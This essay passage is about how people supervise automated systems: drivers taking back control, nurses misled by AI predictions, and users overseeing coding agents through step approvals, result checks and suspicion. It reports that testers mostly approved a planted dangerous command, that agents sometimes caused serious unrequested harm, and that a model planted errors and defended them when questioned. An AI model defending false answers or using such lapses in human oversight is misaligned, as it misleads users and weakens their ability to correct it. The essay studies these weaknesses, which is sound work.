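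This knowledge helps less when an interruption does little harm. If a driver lost 2 points instead of 10 for a needless takeover, taking over after every wobble would gain 4,560 points, and knowing about the roadworks would add only 180 more.

### Drivers who take back control

Researchers have studied takeovers most thoroughly in automated cars. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a standard that defines a driving system's "operational design domain" as the conditions the system is designed for. One system's domain might be motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. The domain is the maker's statement of where the system should work, so it gives drivers a rough guide to the error boundary. But a system can fail inside its domain and may cope well outside it.

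The same standard divides automation into levels. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and must notice trouble unaided. At level 3, the driver may look away but must respond when the system requests a takeover. At level 4, the system can bring the car to safety without help. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins stopping on its own.

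*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers respond. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 81 metres. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and after practising a takeover, and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone.

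Takeover times usually end when the driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel, which can happen before the driver understands the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between one and 20 seconds. Participants then marked where the other cars were on a plan of the road. The longer they had watched, the more accurately they did this, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who responds in 2.7 seconds may therefore change lanes without knowing how fast the car behind is approaching.

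A driver who can foresee the system's limits can start regaining awareness before the takeover request. If the car can't handle roadworks and its sensors detect them seven seconds ahead, a driver who waits for the alarm has seven seconds to regain awareness and take over, while one who knows about the limit can put the book down at the first roadworks sign, perhaps 20 seconds earlier. Foresight also helps with failures that trigger no alarm, such as when the system doesn't recognise a parked car as an obstacle.

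Telling drivers about a system's limits may not be enough, however. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track. Eventually a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane, and the system did not react. The researchers had explained the system's limitations, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 28 per cent hit the object while looking at it. These drivers detected the obstacle without delay but seem to have expected the car to deal with it, after it had dealt with everything else for so long. To act in time, a driver has to recognise that the car won't stop for this particular object.

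### Nurses and misleading predictions

Nurses who monitor patients from a distance have more time than drivers, but they too must spot trouble while it develops. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely each of ten past patients was to need emergency care. The researchers compared unaided judgement with three kinds of AI support: showing the AI's prediction, marking the patient data behind it, and doing both.

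Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that participants performed 50 to 60 per cent better when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and more than 100 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These figures can't be changes in the share of right answers, which could not fall by more than 100 per cent. Performance fell sharply even when the patient data on the screen didn't support the prediction, so the participants had the evidence to catch the error, much as the drivers could see the obstacle.

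If every prediction either raised performance by 55 per cent or lowered it by 100 per cent, the AI would help on average as long as fewer than about 35 per cent of its predictions were misleading. A hospital might buy a system on that basis, but the average weights all changes in performance equally. The harm from wrongly reassuring a nurse about a patient close to cardiac arrest can far outweigh the benefit of slightly improving another nurse's judgement of a stable patient.

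Morey and colleagues conclude from this that developers should test people and the algorithm together, because neither the algorithm's accuracy nor the nurses' unaided skill shows how the nurses will respond to its predictions. They also conclude that the tests should include cases on which the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. A random sample would contain too few failures. If an AI is badly wrong about 2 per cent of patients, a random sample of 100 patients would include only about two such cases, and the test would mostly measure how nurses respond to good advice.

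A test in which the model fails often may make participants more suspicious than they would be on a ward. To estimate the benefit in practice, the hospital would also have to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs. The participants were mostly students judging past records, so the study doesn't measure how quickly a nurse would notice a patient getting worse in real time.

### How users supervise AI agents

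Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. The increase took roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

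Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's suggested explanation is that experienced users no longer approve each action and instead watch for signs of trouble, perhaps with a better sense of when to step in.

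Someone who had learned what errors the agent makes would behave this way, which would be encouraging, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, so part of the rise in interruptions may be a change in how users stop it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether something was wrong when people interrupted.

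Most turns gave users little to supervise, since half lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. A user who checks on a task after 45 minutes has much more to catch up on than a driver who looks up from a phone.

Agents can also ask the user to step in. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Users who rely on these questions, like drivers who rely on a car's takeover alarm, have no protection from mistakes that the system doesn't detect.

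Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while humans stay involved, and finds no significant acceleration of that research from end to end. These findings don't show how often the AI is wrong, because people may be involved to choose what to study as well as to correct mistakes.

### Approving every step

Users can supervise an agent in three main ways, which differ in when users check on the agent and what they need to know about its failures.

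| Approach | When the user looks | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every step | Before each action | Which single actions would do damage |
| Checking only the result | After the agent finishes | Which faults a finished result may hide |
| Intervening on suspicion | While it works, if something seems wrong | Which tasks and signs come before a failure |

A person who approves every step needs the least foresight and can, in principle, stop every harmful action in time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this in practice. A research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands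 early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

These testers had probably stopped reading the requests rather than lacked the knowledge to judge them, since the commands were clearly dangerous. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and each request took five seconds to approve, a user who caught 5 per cent of the dangerous ones would spend almost 28 hours approving requests for each one caught.

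Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses software to check each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review to the software's would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic ran this comparison to support its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the comparison, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

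Users reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. This may be because they disagree with plans more often. But a plan also gives them a better chance to use what they know about the agent's weaknesses, because they make one substantial decision while it is still easy to change course. A user who knows that the agent often misunderstands how a company stores customer records can look for that mistake in the plan, before the agent has written any code.

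### Checking only the result

A user who waits for the result avoids needless interruptions and can judge the work as a whole. Waiting fails if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, though a long task can contain hundreds of actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch an agent's errors, and concludes that people must assess the agent's work while the task is running.

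*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people miss faults in finished work. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed those checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

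Few of them accepted the code without looking. The table shows how far they got with the 71 defects.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect (two of them by another route) | 28 |

The largest drop comes between general checking and examining a specific risk. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the example supplied with the task nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The participants therefore needed an idea of what might be wrong before their checks could help much.

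Programming skill helped somewhat in finding defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference. Experience with agents may still teach people about the errors agents really make, which may differ from the defects the researchers planted.

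Showing people the agent's steps as well as its result doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, people missed small but important errors in a log of an agent's actions. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully.

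How people work may show whether they are checking the model's work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used GPT-4 for 15-minute tasks. Participants ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model to include plausible errors and defend them. They used software to group similar stretches of activity, and compared the groups by how much the planted errors had affected people's final answers.

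They found five patterns:

- When planning the trip, people who kept more errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer did so one to three times and edited what they had pasted.
- People who kept fewer errors often read the task carefully before they turned to the model.
- In the ranking task, people whom the model misled more went back to its answer for each item. Others read it once and then did the ranking themselves.
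- In the summary task, people who kept more errors moved quickly to large blocks of text, while others made small corrections to particular words.
- Some of the people whom the model misled in the ranking task had paused and questioned its answer, but then accepted it.

These are correlations, and a person in a hurry might both paste more and miss more errors without trusting the model more than others do. Some groups were also small. The last pattern, for example, came from nine people. The study covers short conversations rather than agents that run for hours, whose users often click and type much less.

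In the programming study, people who found the hidden defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. A supervisor who appears inactive may be thinking, so software that treats inactivity as inattention could interrupt the most careful users.

### Intervening on suspicion

A user who intervenes only on suspicion doesn't have to keep approving actions or wait for a finished result, but it is hard to know when to be suspicious. Dissanayake and colleagues found that a visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one that had visibly failed, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the result is only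 suggestive.

People showed a more lasting improvement after they saw the results of their first three tasks, halfway through the experiment. They fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects before that and 51 per cent afterwards. They checked about as often as before but recognised more defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant said that an unexpected failure had suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". That belief would be harder to maintain through weeks of ordinary work in which the agent was nearly always right.

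Suspicion also does little good if the user turns to the same AI to resolve it. Some of the nine people who hesitated in the study by Liu and colleagues had noticed real problems, and one pointed out in a question that there is no air on the moon. The model defended its answer, and they accepted it. In the programming study, some participants asked the agent to check its own code. A user who knows that a model is unreliable about ticket prices, for example, has a reason to look them up elsewhere, however convincingly the model defends its answer.

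Users who know where an agent tends to fail can spend less time checking its work, because they can decide in advance which tasks to examine. In the programming study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although part of the difference is time spent on repairs. Suppose a careful check takes five extra minutes and always finds a defect, and that ten of 100 finished tasks are defective, including eight of the 20 that involve refunds. Checking only the refund tasks would find eight defects in 100 extra minutes, while checking every task would find all ten in 500.

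| Tasks checked carefully | Defects found | Extra minutes | Minutes per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| 20 at random | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| The 20 that involve refunds | 8 | 100 | 12.5 |

Checking the remaining 80 tasks would take another 400 minutes and find two more defects. That would be worthwhile only if a missed defect caused more than 200 minutes of work, which might be true of an error in customers' bills but probably not of a layout error in an internal report.
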